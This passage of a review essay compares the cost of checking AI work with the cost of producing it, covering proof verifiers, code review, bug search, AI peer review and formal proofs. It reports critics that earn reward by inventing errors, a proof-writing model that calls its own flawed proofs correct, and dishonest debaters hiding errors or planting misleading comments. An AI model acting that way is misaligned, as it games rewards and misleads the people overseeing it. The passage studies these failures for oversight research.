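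A critic can also earn rewards by inventing errors, as the bluffing critics in debate training did. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, met this problem when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. Experts had scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier's reward was

1 − |its score − the experts' score|.

A verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that didn't exist. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the errors were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its criticism raised the average rating from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

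Checking a criticism is easier than finding an error from scratch, so the team could label new proofs automatically. The verifier criticised each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every alleged error. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

At first, when the proof-writing model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The team therefore gave honest self-assessment 24% of the weight in the model's reward.

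For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticism to write 512 improved proofs per round for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. If every improved proof also received 64 checks, a full run would take about 8,300 proofs and 530,000 checks for a single problem. By number of attempts, checking would take 64 times as much work as writing.

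With this method, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Because the number of proofs grew along with the number of checks, these results don't show how much the checking contributed. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that computation spent on checking could instead be used to generate more candidate solutions.

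If each check independently has a 5% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 checks will find it 96% of the time. But false alarms also accumulate. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. A low false alarm rate therefore matters more as the number of checks grows.

Repeating a check also fails to catch errors when the checker makes the same mistake every time. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), standard methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs. A method that checked every step caught all ten invalid proofs but accepted only eight of the eleven valid ones. It rejected one valid proof because it applied a definition literally, whereas the human expert had relied on an unstated convention.

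### The price of a bug

The most detailed cost data come from code review. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,000 code changes, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. A review cost $2.97 on average, or about $4.13 per bug found. If only one change in ten had a bug, each bug found would cost about $41, because the model would also have to review the nine changes without bugs.

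More reasoning improved detection, but with steeply diminishing returns. Raising the reasoning effort of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from its lowest to its highest setting increased the share of bugs it found from about 36% to 57% and multiplied the cost by 23. Each additional bug therefore cost, on average, about 38 times as much as one found at the lowest setting.

Other changes were cheaper. Asking for a more comprehensive list of problems improved detection by up to 5.8 points for about 10% more money. Pooling five separate reviews by one model improved it by 4.7 points at 5.5 times the cost.

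The models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, but they identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. They therefore rarely missed a bug because they had looked in the wrong file.

Searching a whole program for bugs is harder than reviewing one change. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that developers had fixed in 20 projects over 18 months, and had models search the code from before the fixes. The table shows each model's total cost divided by the number of these bugs it found. The last column shows the extra cost of each higher setting divided by the number of extra bugs it found.

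| Model and effort | Known bugs found | Total cost | Cost per bug | Cost per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | $8 | $0.06 | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 7.6% | $15 | $0.08 | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 13.0% | $55 | $0.17 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | $131 | $0.31 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 11.4% | $276 | $0.99 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 16.9% | $678 | $1.63 | $2.98 |
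| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | $1,185 | $2.32 | $5.29 |

Only about 7% of the reported problems matched a known bug, regardless of effort. A panel of models judged about 85% of a sample of reports to be valid, and human graders mostly agreed. The models found real bugs, but usually not the ones developers had fixed. The low match rate matters less for a debater that needs only one serious flaw than for one that has to find a particular flaw.

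A higher price doesn't guarantee better detection. In the security test by Yang, Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the flaws at $0.44 per review and Grok 4.6 found 78.1% at $3.20, but the difference in detection wasn't statistically significant. After adjusting for difficulty, Opus used about as many tokens on the flaws it missed as on those it found. A security tool from Anthropic raised Opus's detection rate by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost. One from OpenAI lowered another model's rate by 8.3 points at five times the cost, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Together, the eight models missed 23 flaws.

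*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compares the compute needed to check code with the compute needed to write it. An AI reviewer at OpenAI found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. A larger token budget mainly reduced false alarms. But the test included only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had already found. Detection also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code when the budget shrank.

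### Proofs, papers and research reports

Structured checking of mathematical proofs written in ordinary language can cost about ten times as much as a direct verdict. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a proof as separate blocks, checks that the rewriting is faithful and then checks each block. This raised the cost of a check from about 2 cents to 17 cents on one set of proofs, and from 9 cents to 97 cents on proofs from research papers. The method gave better results than spending the extra money on repeating the direct method would have.

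Different models also notice different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so this comparison leaves out the work an honest author would have to do to answer them.

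False alarms are common where claims are hard to check. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI reviewers read papers without planted errors. A panel judged that 30% of the leading models' mathematical objections to astrophysics papers were clearly false, as were 67% of those to machine-learning papers. The figure for general objections was 3%.

Checking a research report requires finding and reading its sources. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10–20% of the claims in AI-written financial reports could not be confirmed from the cited sources. Some sources gave a different date, and at least one didn't exist.

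*DeepFact* (2026) measured the cost of checking claims in model outputs. When a general research agent searched more deeply, the cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, but accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. A system designed for checking details reached 83.4% accuracy. At $0.18 per claim, with 10–20% of claims unsupported, finding each unsupported claim would cost $0.90 to $1.80 even with a perfect checker.

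### Errors chosen to be hard to find

Most of the code-review and research-report data concern accidental errors. A text often contains several of these, which gives a critic more chances to find one. For example, an AI checker used in *To Err Is Human* (2025) reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper.

Researchers can control how hard errors are to find by planting them. *FLAWS* (2025) had models insert errors into scientific papers and kept only those that a model then failed to locate. It kept 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT-5, so GPT-5 had to write about 14 errors for each one that a single search missed. Hiding an error can therefore take a dishonest debater some computation too, although more searching might have found some of the errors that were kept.

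*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) used a similar approach to insert subtle errors into competition proofs. Training on these proofs brought the model's grades closer to experts' grades.

People often miss planted errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), AI critics found many more inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when given eight AI-written criticisms. Using the AI's criticisms took them little extra time and didn't make their own criticism noticeably less valid.

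A false explanation can also keep a model from finding an error. In one task from the code-review test by Yang, He and colleagues, a comment and the description of the change both wrongly said that the code behaved as intended, and every model that the researchers examined accepted the faulty line. The comment was false by accident, but a dishonest coder could write one like it on purpose in a few words.

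None of these experiments covers obfuscated arguments, since someone who plants an error knows where it is. Even the sneaky prover's solutions to school problems were short enough for a checker to read in full.

### When a computer can check the proof

When a debater proves a claim in Lean, the opponent no longer has to search for a flaw in the reasoning, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the debater claims.

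Formal proofs of some theorems have become cheap to produce. *VERITAS* (2026) reports a search method that proved theorems in Lean that a model had failed to prove with a single call. Each cost two to three cents, compared with seven to eight cents for earlier methods. Harder theorems can require far more computation. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal proofs, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad only with intensive computation.

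The compute needed to produce a successful result should include failed attempts. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), which used another proof language, one model succeeded once in 100 attempts, so its single proof took the compute of all 100. Counting attempts can mislead because some use many more tokens than others, so *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) also compares methods with equal token budgets.

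Cryptographic proofs give the clearest measured ratio between the two sides' compute. They can show that a particular model produced an output without the checker rerunning the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured one such system on a seven-billion-parameter model with a 1,024-token input.

| Step | Time | Relative to running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | about 0.1 seconds | 1 |
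| Producing the proof | 33.6 seconds | 341 |
| Checking the proof | 18 microseconds | about 1/5,500 |

Producing the proof takes the honest side 341 times as much computation as the original run. Checking it takes about one 1.9-millionth of the time needed to produce it. The proof only establishes that the model ran as stated, so the check doesn't detect whether the model's answer is false.
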